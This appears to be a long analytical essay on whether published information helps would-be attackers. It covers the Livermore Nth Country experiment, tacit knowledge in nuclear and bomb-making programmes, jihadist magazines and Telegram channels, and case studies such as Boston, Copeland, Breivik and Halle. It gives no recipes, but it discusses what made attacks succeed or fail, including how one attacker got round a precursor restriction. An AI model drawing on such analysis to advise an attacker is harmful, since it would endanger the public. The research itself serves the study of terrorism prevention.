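The committee had reprinted the drawing from a 1995 issue of *U.S. News & World Report*. The magazine's artist had based it on information from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. Meanwhile, a congressman accused a former energy secretary of leaking the drawing from classified files.

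A shared error is much better evidence of copying than a shared correct idea, because two people can reach the correct idea independently but are unlikely to make the same odd mistake. It is also better evidence than a manual on a suspect's shelf. Investigators could check whether a homemade weapon reproduces a known misprint. This would rarely work for a state's warhead, because outsiders don't get to examine it and its designers would have corrected the error before a successful test.

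### The Nth Country Experiment

Fission weapons are the more relevant case for newcomers, since everyone has to start with them. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory, one of the two American centres for nuclear weapons design, tried to measure how far a newcomer could get using open literature. American analysts had begun to call the next country to get the bomb the "Nth country". In spring 1964 Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible weapon from public sources alone. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left.

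The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that has collected the surviving records, describes the rules. The physicists could use computers and technical support, but only with unclassified information. They communicated with the supervising committee in writing, so that nobody who knew the answers could give them away by "raised eyebrows". Their weapon had to be powerful enough to matter to a small country's foreign relations. They picked the harder of the two basic types of fission bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real Nth country's government might have preferred quick results.

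By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design ready for a "hypothetical test". Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a senior weapons designer, told them the design would have produced an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

Whether the design would have worked is still disputed. In *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) pointed out that censors had removed nearly everything in the official report that bears on the question. In the surviving fragments of their critique, the reviewers noted that Livermore's own calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' figures, and they thought the physicists' confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspected that the design would have yielded a few kilotons at most, if anything.

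Records that the Archive published in 2025 add some support to the view that the experiment succeeded. In his introduction to the classified briefings, Frank said that only two facts about the experiment were not secret, and one was that it had succeeded. A State Department notice likewise referred to a "workable" design. However, neither document defines success, and a bomb that fell short of its designers' expectations could still destroy the centre of a city.

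Even if the design was sound, the experiment tested only part of the problem, because the physicists built nothing. Their plan assumed that the Nth country had reactors, processing plants, explosives works and machine shops. Plutonium production was the largest expense, typically estimated at $60 million in 1960s money for the facilities, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

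The experiment also bears on Morland's article. Dobson and Selden thought their fission design was credible without a test explosion, but they wrote that "we see no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing." A country that learns the idea from a magazine still has to test its own version with nuclear explosions, which other countries can usually detect.

### Threats without bombs

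Non-state actors have mostly used published nuclear information to frighten others. In its 1997 study, the U.S. Department of Justice counted about 117 threats since 1970 to detonate a nuclear device, or roughly four a year. Around half included sketches or phrases taken from public material, including thrillers. The department knew of nobody who had used published information to build a device "producing a nuclear yield."

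An extortionist does not need a bomb, only a letter that the authorities cannot immediately dismiss, and published diagrams may well have helped with that. The count cannot be read as 117 failed attempts, and it is close to worthless as evidence about would-be builders, because it does not show how many of the 117 ever tried to obtain anything.

Al-Qaeda is a better example of intent. Jamal al-Fadl, a former member, testified in a New York court in 2001 that the group had tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s. In August 2001 Osama bin Laden met two Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan. Nobody has produced evidence that the group ever obtained enough material for a weapon. It had money, patience and access to anything in a public library, and the scientists could have explained much more, but the group would still have needed the material.

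Fission bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, neither of which can be mined in usable form. Producing either has historically required large-scale industry. MacKenzie reports that 45,000 people worked on building the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. The uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, consumed more electricity in 1945 than Canada generated during the whole war. China's programme involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants trained to look for uranium. Modern methods need much less, but they still require specialized plants that are hard for a group without territory to build or hide. Such a group has to steal or buy its material, which states guard closely.

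This materials barrier is lower for governments than it used to be. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that even developing countries may now be technically able to enrich uranium with basic centrifuges, a 1960s technology. He told MIT News that he had studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes, and he concluded that governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb. If Kemp is right, many countries have no nuclear weapons mainly because they do not intend to build them, so their restraint is weak evidence of whether they could follow a design.

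### Would the instructions be enough?

Suppose that a group or a small state did get the material. MacKenzie and Spinardi's main argument is that public documents would still leave it well short of a bomb, because weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, made the opposite assumption. A future Nobel laureate, Eugene Wigner, advised Teller not to bother joining Los Alamos, since designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

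The history of copying is their most striking evidence. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet designers needed four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the original had taken. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet their copy took five years and differed from the American design. China reportedly gave Pakistan the complete design of a tested weapon. One American official remarked that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try", and the Pakistanis still needed several years to master the design.

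MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer models could not replace judgement, which people acquired by working with experienced colleagues and seeing their own predictions tested.

There are several good objections, many of which the two sociologists raise themselves. The copying countries had to produce their fissile material from scratch at the same time, so nobody knows how much of the four or five years they spent on design. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress judgement and testing, although colleagues who favoured a ban agreed that both were important. The most awkward objection is that the first tests of the Soviet, British, French and Chinese programmes all seem to have worked. If missing skills were a severe obstacle,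 some should have failed. Livermore's first two tests did fail, in 1953, despite full access to Los Alamos's data, but its designers had tried something new.

Tacit knowledge can also become explicit. A critic in Physics Today's *Constraining potential bomb builders* objects that there is "no permanent sharp line" between the two, since a trick of the trade becomes explicit once somebody publishes it. Manufacturers can also build skill into machines. Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands" and that laboratories now buy as a machine. Even so, Iraq had no working nuclear weapon design by 1991, after some fifteen years, although it had bought advanced equipment from Western companies and collected the open literature thoroughly. Its worst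 shortage, MacKenzie writes, was of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid had also destroyed a reactor.

Dennis's own conclusion fits this evidence best. He calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", meaning that a programme without it fails more often, spends more and takes longer, but a determined state eventually succeeds.

It is much less clear whether the same holds for a small group. All the well-documented programmes aimed to start an arsenal and spent heavily to make it reliable. A terrorist group might settle for one crude device with an uncertain and much smaller yield. MacKenzie and Spinardi do not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could make one fairly quickly if they had the material. According to the National Security Archive, Selden, who had helped design the Nth country's bomb, thought that terrorists could do it, but only with great technical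 skill and ample resources.

### What carries over to states and to small groups

Lack of the knowledge in Morland's article could have held back a state that already had fission weapons for a while, as Warren feared. MacKenzie and Spinardi's findings lend him some support. Their interviewees thought that explicit knowledge helped more in developing a hydrogen bomb than in developing a fission bomb, so a correct outline would have been more useful to a country in India's position than to a beginner. But the help was probably small. Good physicists could work out the idea, five countries had found it or been told it without the magazine, and the two countries that later claimed hydrogen bombs show no sign of having hurried. The record can rule out a dramatic acceleration, but it covers too few countries to rule out a modest one.

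The article's publication was almost no test of whether a lack of knowledge stops small groups. In the multiplying model, if the chance of getting fissile material is one in a million, raising the chance of having the knowledge from 0.01 to 0.5 keeps the expected number of attacks so close to zero that we could not detect the difference even after decades of observation. We would expect to have seen no attacks since 1979 whether the knowledge was worthless to terrorists or extremely useful to anyone who had the material.

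If somebody stole enough fissile material, a sound fission design would help them a great deal, while an outline of the hydrogen bomb would still help very little. That is a reason to keep detailed fission designs secret, even while guarding the material provides most of the protection. The nuclear record is also a limited guide to other weapons, since explosives and many poisons require nothing comparable to the uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge.

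## Online jihadist manuals

Al-Qaeda never got the material for a nuclear weapon, but it had ordinary explosives and people who knew how to use them. In the 1990s it taught bomb-making in camps in Afghanistan, which recruits could reach fairly easily. Anne Stenersen's *‘Bomb-Making for Beginners’* (2013) describes how skill passed from person to person there. One recruit, Tarek el-Sawah, had already fought in Afghanistan and Bosnia. Al-Qaeda's chief bomb-maker and another specialist trained him further, and he then taught others and wrote a 400-page manual. He had years of practice when he wrote it, while most of its later readers would have none. Al-Qaeda seems to have understood this difference, since around 2000 it taught some theoretical subjects by letter but kept practical training in the camps.

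The American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 closed those camps. Recruits could still train in Pakistan's border areas, but security services watched for them and drones killed some instructors. Al-Qaeda's leaders increasingly told supporters to attack the countries where they lived and to learn what they needed from the internet, even though training abroad gave an attacker a better chance of success.

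Sympathisers were already posting instructions on discussion forums, at first in writing and from about 2006 also on video. Stenersen's earlier article *The Internet* (2008) concluded that this material was a "resource bank" run by sympathisers, since al-Qaeda made little organised effort to teach online.

In 2010 al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen launched *Inspire*, an English-language magazine that mixed propaganda with practical advice. *Online Jihadi Instructional Content*, by Conway, Parker and Looney, counted 34 instructional guides in its first 15 issues. Twelve were bomb guides for beginners, with an average of nearly 32 instructional pictures each. Islamic State, a rival group that then held much of Syria and Iraq, launched *Rumiyah* in September 2016. Its guides covered knives, vehicles, arson and hostage-taking, but not bombs.

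### What the Telegram channels carried

By 2017, Islamic State's supporters had moved to the messaging app Telegram, where an administrator could post large files to everyone who joined a channel. In *Trucks, Knives, Bombs, Whatever* (2018), Bennett Clifford examined 98 English-language channels from the second half of 2017 and found that 45.9 percent carried instructions for making explosives or bombs.

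That figure applies only to the 98 pro-Islamic State channels that Clifford picked because their main purpose was to distribute instructions. They made up 16.2 percent of the channels that the research programme had collected in that period, so the 45 with explosives instructions come to about 7 percent of the whole collection, not counting any other channels that included a bomb manual among their propaganda. Clifford also counted each new version of a channel separately, and one channel reappeared at least 25 times as its administrators replaced versions that Telegram had deleted. The average channel had 99 members.

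Like the Cookbook, the channels mostly collected material that was already public. Administrators reposted a 1950s US Army manual, a recipe from a guide to preparing for disasters and old articles from *Inspire*.

More than 70 percent of the channels also gave advice on avoiding detection, which worried Clifford more than the attack guides did. Almost anyone can install an encrypted messaging app correctly on the first try. So even if the channels taught nobody to build a bomb, they may have lowered the execution barrier by making it harder for police to find people who could already build one.

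According to ASIS International's account of Europol's 2026 terrorism report, recruitment and attack planning now take place on social media, encrypted messaging and gaming platforms.

### Why reading was not enough

The political scientist Michael Kenney thinks people greatly overrate what would-be attackers can learn online. Kenney's *Beyond the Internet* (2010) uses the Greek words *techne* and *mētis*, which correspond closely to explicit and tacit knowledge. The internet spreads *techne* well but *mētis* poorly, and Kenney thinks attackers need both. Kenney suggests this is one likely reason al-Qaeda had not made more use of online training.

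Kenney's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, based on five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, reports that the doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 lacked the bomb-making skill of the "petty criminals" who had bombed London's transport system two years earlier. One of the two 2007 attackers was actually an engineer, which strengthens the comparison. The attackers had researched bomb-making online and were far more used to studying technical material than most people, but their bombs still failed.

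Stenersen describes a group in Ohio with the same problem. In 2004 and 2005, Mohammad Amawi and two other men collected training videos and manuals in the hope of fighting American forces in Iraq. They could not tell which material was good, and one wanted to train recruits with a video that was probably too advanced for beginners. So they looked for a teacher, and found a former special forces soldier who was working for the FBI. A lack of tacit knowledge can stop a plot indirectly, because someone who can't learn alone has to approach other people, any of whom may report him.

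Kenney's work counts against the third line of the argument from free information, the claim that a lack of knowledge is not what holds attackers back, though people sometimes cite the work to show that manuals are harmless. If Kenney is right, a great many attackers were held back because they had explicit knowledge but lacked tacit knowledge, and anything that could teach them the tacit part would be dangerous.

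### An explosives course with six examinees

On 20 April 2011, a member of a jihadist internet forum opened a beginners' course in explosives and poisons. He said he was acting for a well-known instructor. He posted lessons, set homework, and answered questions publicly and in private messages. Stenersen tracked the public part of the course.

The discussion had 19,198 views by November, but only 58 members posted in it, nine of them more than ten times. Six took the exam at the end of the first part. About two weeks in, the instructor lost his internet access, and nobody explained why. The assistant continued alone until 21 May, when he also disappeared and the course ended after ten lessons.

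Kenney could reasonably take the course as support for his argument. Despite thousands of curious visitors, it attracted perhaps ten or twenty students and collapsed when one or two people stopped logging in. Nobody knows how many of the students were police, or whether any of them ever built anything.

Stenersen concluded more cautiously that the courses were marginal but had become more organised since 2008, with illustrated notes and video clips in the same lesson. Stenersen also thought they mattered most for less dedicated people who do not know where to start. There are likely to be many more people like that than people patient and capable enough to do without a course. One of the latter was Dhiren Barot, a British member of al-Qaeda who spent months planning attacks on underground car parks from scientific articles and library books. Timothy McVeigh and Anders Breivik both largely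 taught themselves.

Stenersen's later paper, *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms*, reports that online material became better designed for teaching over about ten years, which made it easier for people to learn alone. Interactive sessions became rarer on open platforms, perhaps because they had moved to encrypted apps where researchers could not observe them. Stenersen regarded interaction as a powerful method that jihadists had not yet fully exploited.

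This is the best reply to Kenney. The line between techne and mētis depends partly on how good the teaching is, since a good video shows things that a written recipe leaves out, and an instructor who answers questions can correct some mistakes. But better teaching does not prove that students build better bombs. Stenersen mentions research which found that online courses can be as effective as classroom ones. That research concerned ordinary education, where a student who misunderstands an instruction is unlikely to be injured.

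### Trained and untrained bombers

If Kenney is right, attackers who trained in person should succeed much more often than those who only read. The two London plots of July 2005 look like a good test because they came two weeks apart and used homemade bombs against the same kinds of target.

On 7 July four men killed 52 people on three Underground trains and a bus. Two of them, Mohammad Sidique Khan and Shehzad Tanweer, had travelled to Pakistan in the months before. According to Stenersen, al-Qaeda's head of external operations had organised their training. Police told the inquest in 2011 that Khan had received calls from phone boxes in Pakistan while the group was preparing its bombs, and that the callers were probably giving advice.

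On 21 July another group tried to repeat the attack. The detonators went off, but the main charges did not explode and nobody died. The group's leader, Muktar Said Ibrahim, had also spent the previous winter in Pakistan, and prosecutors said he had trained there for jihad, so the group is not a clear example of untrained attackers. A document that came to light years later, attributed to the British al-Qaeda organiser Rashid Rauf, describes dealings with both groups.

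The two groups had similar contacts in Pakistan but got opposite results, so they are not a test of camp training against online instructions. If the police were right about Khan's phone calls, being able to consult an instructor during the work may have mattered as much as the time spent training, although two groups are far too few to establish that.

A wider set of cases is more useful.

| Attack | Where the attackers learned | What happened |
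|---|---|---|
| London, 7 July 2005 | Two of the four trained in Pakistan | Four bombs exploded, killing 52 people |
| London, 21 July 2005 | The leader had been to Pakistan, for training according to prosecutors | The main charges failed |
| London and Glasgow, 2007 | Online research | The car bombs failed, and one attacker died of burns |
| Times Square, New York, 2010 | The Pakistani Taliban trained the bomber | The car bomb failed |
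| Boston Marathon, 2013 | *Inspire*, with no proven training | Two bombs exploded, killing three people |
| Brussels Central Station, 2017 | No known training | The bomb failed, and a soldier shot the attacker dead |
| Port Authority terminal, New York, 2017 | *Inspire*, by the bomber's reported account | The bomb hurt mainly the bomber |

Trained people failed twice in this table and an apparently untrained pair succeeded once, so training is neither necessary nor sufficient, but it still seems to help. Clifford observes that attackers trained or directed by Islamic State built working bombs in Paris, Brussels and Manchester between 2015 and 2017, using a type of explosive that untrained plotters found difficult and dangerous to make.

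That comparison does not fully isolate the effect of training, because trained attackers usually also had money, accomplices and an organisation behind them, any of which could explain their success. One of the failed attackers Clifford counts as untrained may also have been trained. The teenager whose bomb only partly worked at Parsons Green station in London in 2017 had told immigration officials that Islamic State trained him to kill. He later said he had made this up.

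Contact with a trainer also creates a risk of detection. Najibullah Zazi learned to make bombs from al-Qaeda in Pakistan in 2008, but the training did not give him enough tacit knowledge to work alone. Back in the United States a year later, he got stuck and emailed a contact for help with the recipe. Intelligence services were monitoring the account, and the email led to his arrest before he could carry out his plan to attack the New York subway.

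### Boston and the same article four years later

The Boston Marathon bombing is the hardest case to reconcile with Kenney's argument. Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev killed three people and injured more than 260 in April 2013. Conway and colleagues report that most analysts trace their bombs to an article in the first issue of *Inspire*. Dzhokhar had a copy of the magazine on his computer and reportedly told FBI agents that the brothers had learned from it. This is much stronger evidence than possession of a manual alone, because the finished devices resembled the instructions.

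It is less certain that the brothers learned only from the magazine. Tamerlan had spent six months in Russia in 2012, mostly in Dagestan, a region with an active insurgency, but investigators have never publicly established that anyone trained him there. In a 2014 court filing, prosecutors argued that the brothers would have struggled to make such bombs without training or help. At the trial a year later, however, prosecutors presented the attack as the work of the two brothers and emphasized *Inspire*. No accomplice in the bomb-making is publicly known.

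In December 2017, Akayed Ullah set off a pipe bomb in a passage near New York's Port Authority bus terminal, but it killed nobody. Clifford writes that Ullah reportedly told investigators he had followed *Inspire*, and that his bomb matched the article that analysts also connect with the Boston bombing.

With roughly the same text, one pair of bombers killed three people and another man mainly injured himself. The difference must have come from how carefully they worked, how much they practised, what they changed, or luck, rather than from the article. This fits Kenney's view that a page is only part of what a bomber needs. But Boston also makes it very hard to argue that the page was worthless, since the brothers had no known teacher and probably wouldn't have built a working bomb as quickly on their own. They could have found other instructions, though, so it is easier to believe, as with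 the Cookbook, that they needed some text than that they needed this one.

Other readers had the instructions but failed to carry out an attack. In 2011, police arrested Naser Abdo, an American soldier who had the same article and bomb components, after a gun-shop employee reported his suspicious behaviour. Whether his bomb would have worked is unknown.

### How many attackers learned online

Famous cases are a poor sample, so larger samples are useful. In *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (2017), Gill, Corner and colleagues built a database of 223 people involved in terrorism in the United Kingdom between 1990 and 2014 who were convicted or died in an attack. They excluded Irish republicans because news reports rarely mentioned their online activity.

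Of the 223, 54 percent had learned something online about what they intended to do (76 percent among cases since 2012). A third had used online material to prepare for an attack, and one in ten had used it to overcome a specific obstacle in their planning.

The odds of having learned online were 3.34 times as high for people who planned to use a bomb as for people who planned other kinds of attack. The difference in probability is smaller than that ratio. If 40 percent of the others had learned online, for instance, about 69 percent of the bomb plotters would have. That is still a large difference, and it is what one would expect if bombs demand more knowledge than other weapons do.

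The odds of having learned online were 2.64 times as high for lone attackers as for members of a group. The paper's summary gives the opposite result, but the version in the main text makes more sense, since a lone attacker has no partners to ask. Plotters who had attended training camps were also more likely than other plotters to have learned online. Camps and websites seem to have supplemented each other, so the table above simplifies by dividing terrorists into the trained and the self-taught.

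These findings don't show that online learning made attacks succeed. People who carried out lethal attacks were more likely to have learned online, but they may have been more serious about everything. Gill and colleagues worked mainly from press reports and counted a behaviour as absent when no report mentioned it. They also cite an earlier study by two of the group, which found that lone attackers increasingly used the internet but that this had not increased their number. On that evidence, the internet largely replaced other ways of learning.

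Schumann, Kenyon and Binder (2025), in *Identifying distinct types of internet use that predict the likelihood of planning*, had better information. They used confidential risk assessments of 377 people convicted of terrorism-related offences in England and Wales, and sorted them by what they had done online:

- Of those who had looked up targets or methods of attack, 86 percent had planned or carried out an attack.
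- Of those who had only read about ideology or extremist groups, 30 percent had.
- Of those who had spread propaganda or talked with other extremists, 21 percent had.

The first group contained only 33 people. Another 48 had also looked up tactics but were counted in the third group because they were active online in other ways, so the 86 percent does not describe everyone who sought such information. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because someone who has already decided to attack has a good reason to look up how. The figures are therefore more useful to a probation officer assessing who is dangerous than to someone studying the effects of manuals.

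MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, came closest to estimating how often *Inspire* helped plotters. According to Conway and colleagues, MI5 said in 2014 that people involved in at least seven of the ten attacks planned in Britain since the magazine first appeared had read it, and that it had "significantly enhanced the capability" of individuals in four of the ten. These figures imply that some plotters read *Inspire* without becoming much more capable. MI5 has not published its reasoning, and a more capable plotter may still fail, but it had access to much more evidence than any academic. If its estimate is even roughly right, written instructions made plotters meaningfully more capable in a substantial minority of plots.

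### How long the ideas took to appear

Michael Zekulin, in *From Inspire to Rumiyah*, listed the tactics that jihadist magazines recommended and looked for the first appearance of each in 166 Islamist plots and attacks by homegrown extremists in 14 Western countries. Some tactics appeared after publication, but often only after considerable time. Zekulin concludes that the instructions did not resonate with readers "in real time".

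Ideas also spread slowly among jihadists. Stenersen mentions an improvised weapon that insurgents were using in Iraq after 2005. A video explaining how to build it appeared on a jihadist forum only about five years later, even though the insurgents were able to make and post one.

A slow response is evidence against the fear that each new issue would set off a wave of attacks, but it is weaker evidence that the guides were useless. The Boston article was nearly three years old when the Tsarnaevs attacked, and seven when Ullah did. A manual stays available, so its most dangerous reader may find it long after publication. Zekulin's method also records only when a tactic first appeared, so it cannot show whether a guide made later attempts at an old tactic, such as bombing, more competent.

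### Trucks and knives

Most of the argument about skill does not apply to truck attacks, because an adult who can drive already has the tacit knowledge and usually the materials. Gill and colleagues found that people who planned arson or unarmed assaults were less likely to have learned online, presumably because they had less to learn.

Texts that propose driving into crowds supply a suggestion more than a skill. *Inspire* proposed it in 2010, and *Rumiyah* did so again in late 2016. A suggestion can still amount to causal use if the reader would not otherwise have thought of the method or tried it, but it is very hard to show that the idea came from a magazine. In July 2016, two months before *Rumiyah* existed, Mohamed Lahouaiej-Bouhlel killed 86 people with a truck in Nice, and everyone who followed the news then knew of the method. Analysts noticed that later attacks in Berlin, London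 and Stockholm resembled *Rumiyah*'s advice, but they resembled the Nice attack just as closely. Reed and Ingram (2017), in *Exploring the Role of Instructional Material in AQAP’s Inspire and ISIS’ Rumiyah*, warn that drawing a causal link is "problematic".

Reed and Ingram think governments pay too much attention to the how-to pages. The instructions filled a handful of pages in each issue, and most of the rest tried to persuade readers that violence was justified and urgent. Their view seems right for vehicle and knife attacks, which require little beyond motive. It is less convincing for bombs, because many highly motivated bombers have failed.

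An attack with simple weapons can still require extensive training. Ten gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008. Firing a rifle is much easier to learn than making explosives, but the gunmen also needed the skill to work as a team over several days. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Terrorists and Internet*, points out that they had spent months in a training camp and argues that they could not have carried out the attack otherwise.

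A shortage of bomb-making skill does not by itself keep the public safe, because attackers can kill many people with trucks. The truck attack in Nice killed more people than the four London bombs of 7 July. Islamic State appears to have recognised this. Clifford suggests that its planners may have preferred a series of simple attacks to a single elaborate one, since the group lost almost nothing when an untrained supporter with a knife failed.

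The attackers who struck Barcelona and nearby Cambrils in August 2017 had bought the materials for a very large bombing. Neither the police nor the difficulty of getting materials had stopped them, but they blew up their own bomb factory while making the explosive. The survivors used vehicles and knives instead, killing 16 people. The group's inability to make the explosive safely did not prevent an attack, but it probably saved a great many lives.

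## Lone attackers who built weapons from published instructions

The Barcelona attackers blew up their own bomb factory, but a few people working alone have built weapons from published instructions and killed people with them. These cases are the strongest evidence that freely available information sometimes leads to attacks.

### David Copeland's nail bombs

David Copeland, a 22-year-old neo-Nazi, planted three nail bombs in London in April 1999. He left one near a crowded bus stop in Brixton, one in the Brick Lane area a week later and one in a Soho pub six days after that. He chose Brixton and Brick Lane to attack black and South Asian people, and the pub to attack gay people. The Soho bomb killed three people, one of them pregnant. The three bombs injured 139 people in total, according to BBC News' *Nail bomber David Copeland loses sentence appeal*.

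Copeland downloaded two manuals at an internet café in London and took them home to study, The Independent reported. The Court of Appeal's *Copeland, R. v* (2011) records that police found printouts in his rented room with detailed instructions for making bombs and timers. This is strong evidence that the instructions helped him build his bombs, because they covered the kind of device he built and he explained to police how he had made all three. He also told police that he had acted alone, and falsely denied any association with militant right-wing groups. He had belonged to the far-right British National Party and then joined the National Socialist Movement, a small neo-Nazi group that made him a local leader shortly before the bombings. But there is no sign that anyone in either group taught him to make bombs.

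He told police he had planned the attacks for three years. The judgment does not state what the attacks cost, but he had been working as an engineer's assistant on the London Underground, and nothing suggests he needed more money than his wages.

All three of Copeland's bombs exploded, which is unusual for a self-taught beginner. In two of the attacks, his plan went wrong after he had planted the bomb. In Brixton, bystanders became suspicious and moved the bomb away from the market stalls. Near Brick Lane, a man took the bag for lost property, carried it to a police station, found it closed, and put the bag in the boot of his car, where the bomb exploded. Nobody died in either attack.

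Copeland then brought the Soho bombing forward because he feared arrest, and made the bomb in a bed and breakfast. A man who had seen the security footage from Brixton led police to him. Copeland had meant to plant a bomb every week, according to SPLC's *Once Again, The Turner Diaries Inspires Bloodshed*. By then he had the knowledge and materials to continue, so his arrest probably saved many people.

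In two later British cases, the men finished their devices but neither carried out a successful attack. Neil Lewington, an admirer of Copeland, kept detonators and bomb-making plans in his bedroom at his parents' house. PinkNews' *Neo-Nazi obsessed with homophobic bomber jailed for six years* (2009) describes how police arrested him for abusing a train conductor and found him carrying two homemade bombs. Dawn's *Briton in nail bomb plot jailed for 18 years* reports that Nicky Reilly accidentally set off his device in the toilets of an Exeter restaurant and injured only himself. It's hard to see how a better manual would have helped Lewington, since he was caught because of how he treated the conductor.

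### Anders Breivik's bomb and his guns

On 22 July 2011, Anders Breivik set off a car bomb outside government offices in Oslo and killed eight people. He then went to a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya, where another 69 people died. Most died from gunshots, according to the official summary in Famous Trials' *Verdict and Sentence in the Anders Breivik Trial*.

Breivik's bomb caused about a tenth of the 77 deaths in his attacks, though people often attribute all of them to what he learned online. The other deaths came from his shooting attack. He had bought the guns legally, after joining a pistol club and applying for a permit like any other Norwegian sport shooter, and he needed no secret or specialised knowledge to use them.

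Breivik is still one of the clearest known cases of someone learning to make a weapon from public sources. He had "no previous knowledge" of explosives, according to a Times Higher Education review of a book by two Norwegian police researchers who drew on his police interviews. Jacob Aasland Ravndal, a terrorism researcher who attended the trial, concluded in *Anders Behring Breivik's use of the Internet and social media* (2013) that Breivik had found all the information he needed online. Breivik claimed to have collected more than 600 manuals, although he tended to exaggerate.

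None of those manuals worked for him as written. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, European governments had made a common commercial product much less useful to bombers, and many of the recipes assumed the old version. Others called for materials he thought too risky to buy. So he had to combine ideas from different texts and experiment. Ravndal writes in VOX-Pol's *The Online Life of a Modern Terrorist* that the attacker appears to have been the first person to get round the restriction.

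This case complicates both sides of the debate. Because of the restriction, he had to do something closer to research than following instructions, and that may well have stopped less persistent people who never came to public attention. But one man with no training still succeeded, though he could not plausibly have done so without a large amount of published material. He gained the tacit knowledge he lacked by practising, without a teacher.

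Breivik began researching explosives in the autumn of 2009, according to Famous Trials' *Anders Breivik (Norway Massacre) Trial*, and soon realised that he could not build a large bomb in his mother's home in Oslo, where he was living. He made the purchases for the attacks between April 2010 and July 2011. In April 2011 he leased a farm, telling the authorities that he would grow sugar beet, and moved there about a month later. He had wanted three bombs, but the work went so slowly that he finished only one.

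Breivik also spent far more than most terrorists. Three quarters of the jihadist plots in FFI's *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* cost less than $10,000 each, while the only total available for Breivik is €130,000, from a copy of the Wikipedia article *Anders Behring Breivik*. That total may be unreliable, since the same article counts nine credit cards where evidence at the trial pointed to 11, and it presumably covers much more than the bomb. *A New Normal* (Reimer and Redhead, 2021), a study of how lone attackers and small cells pay for their plans, reports that his money came from investments and from a business selling fake diplomas online.

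Norway had several chances to stop Breivik that were unrelated to manuals. The 22 July Commission (2012), the official inquiry, concluded that the authorities could have prevented the bombing by carrying out security measures they had already adopted. The government had decided to protect its main building against car bombs, but Breivik was still able to park outside. The Police Security Service had also received a tip about his purchases. The commission found that the service could have become aware of him with better working methods, but did not say that it should have averted the attacks.

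Breivik's bomb did not collapse the building, as he had wanted it to. He later said that if it had, he would have surrendered at a police station instead of going to Utøya. Nobody can verify this, and Breivik is not a reliable witness about himself. If his claim is true, the attack on Utøya, the deadliest part of the day, was his fallback after the bomb partly failed.

### The 2013 pistol and the fight over its files

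Until recently, making a gun at home took some skill in metalwork. In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, published files for a pistol that people could make almost entirely on a 3D printer, a machine that builds objects from layers of plastic. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days.

The pistol was poor. It fired one shot at a time, and when police in New South Wales, Australia, printed and tested two copies, one burst. The pistol is not known to have killed anyone. But Wilson mainly wanted to show that governments could no longer control guns by controlling factories and shops, which he could do even with a poor gun.

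The US State Department ordered Wilson's organisation, Defense Distributed, to take the files down. It argued that putting them online amounted to exporting weapons data without a licence. Wilson complied, but other people already had copies. In 2015 he sued, arguing that the files were speech and the order was an unconstitutional restraint on publication.

In 2016 a federal appeals court declined to lift the restriction while the case continued. It reasoned that wrongly keeping the restriction would harm Wilson's rights temporarily, while wrongly lifting it could harm national security permanently, because nobody can recall a file once it is online. Judge Warren had compared the two possible mistakes in much the same way in 1979, in the similar dispute over *The Progressive*. The argument is weaker when the files have already been online, although a court order might still keep them from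 becoming easier to find.

In 2018 the government reversed its position and settled with Wilson, agreeing to allow publication, but a group of states sued and a judge in Seattle blocked the plan. Two years later officials moved most gun files from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's, which still restrict posting ready-to-print files openly online. An appeals court let that change go ahead in 2021. Meanwhile, hobbyists had been publishing better designs, many of which combined printed and metal parts.

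### Halle

On 9 October 2019, Yom Kippur, the holiest day in the Jewish calendar, Stephan Balliet tried to enter a synagogue in Halle, Germany, where about 50 people were praying, but the door held. He shot dead a woman walking past, then drove to a kebab restaurant and killed a young man there. He streamed the attack online. A court later sentenced him to life in prison.

Balliet made the guns he used, at least one of them from a design that a gun enthusiast had published years earlier. The guns jammed repeatedly. German prosecutors said that only his poor aim and the guns' unreliability saved nine other people he fired at, according to The Algemeiner's *German Synagogue Gunman Confesses to Crime and to Antisemitic Motive* (2019).

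Printed parts played only a minor role in the Halle attack, although news reports often describe it as an attack with printed guns. HSToday calls it the first terrorist attack with partly printed guns, but quotes law enforcement agencies as saying that the printed parts were "non-essential". Researchers at King's College London, whom 3D Printing Industry interviewed, also found that none of the weapons was entirely printed. Ordinary metalworking from a published plan was more relevant, and Balliet could have done that without a printer.

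The Jerusalem Post's *Did German gun control laws prevent a much worse massacre in Halle?* raises the possibility that strict laws saved lives by leaving Balliet with bad weapons. This is plausible, but he might have built his own guns even if he could have bought better ones, because he was building them partly for an audience. His manifesto listed "proving the viability of improvised weapons" as his first goal, ahead of killing people, and he reportedly had some factory-made weapons and did not use them.

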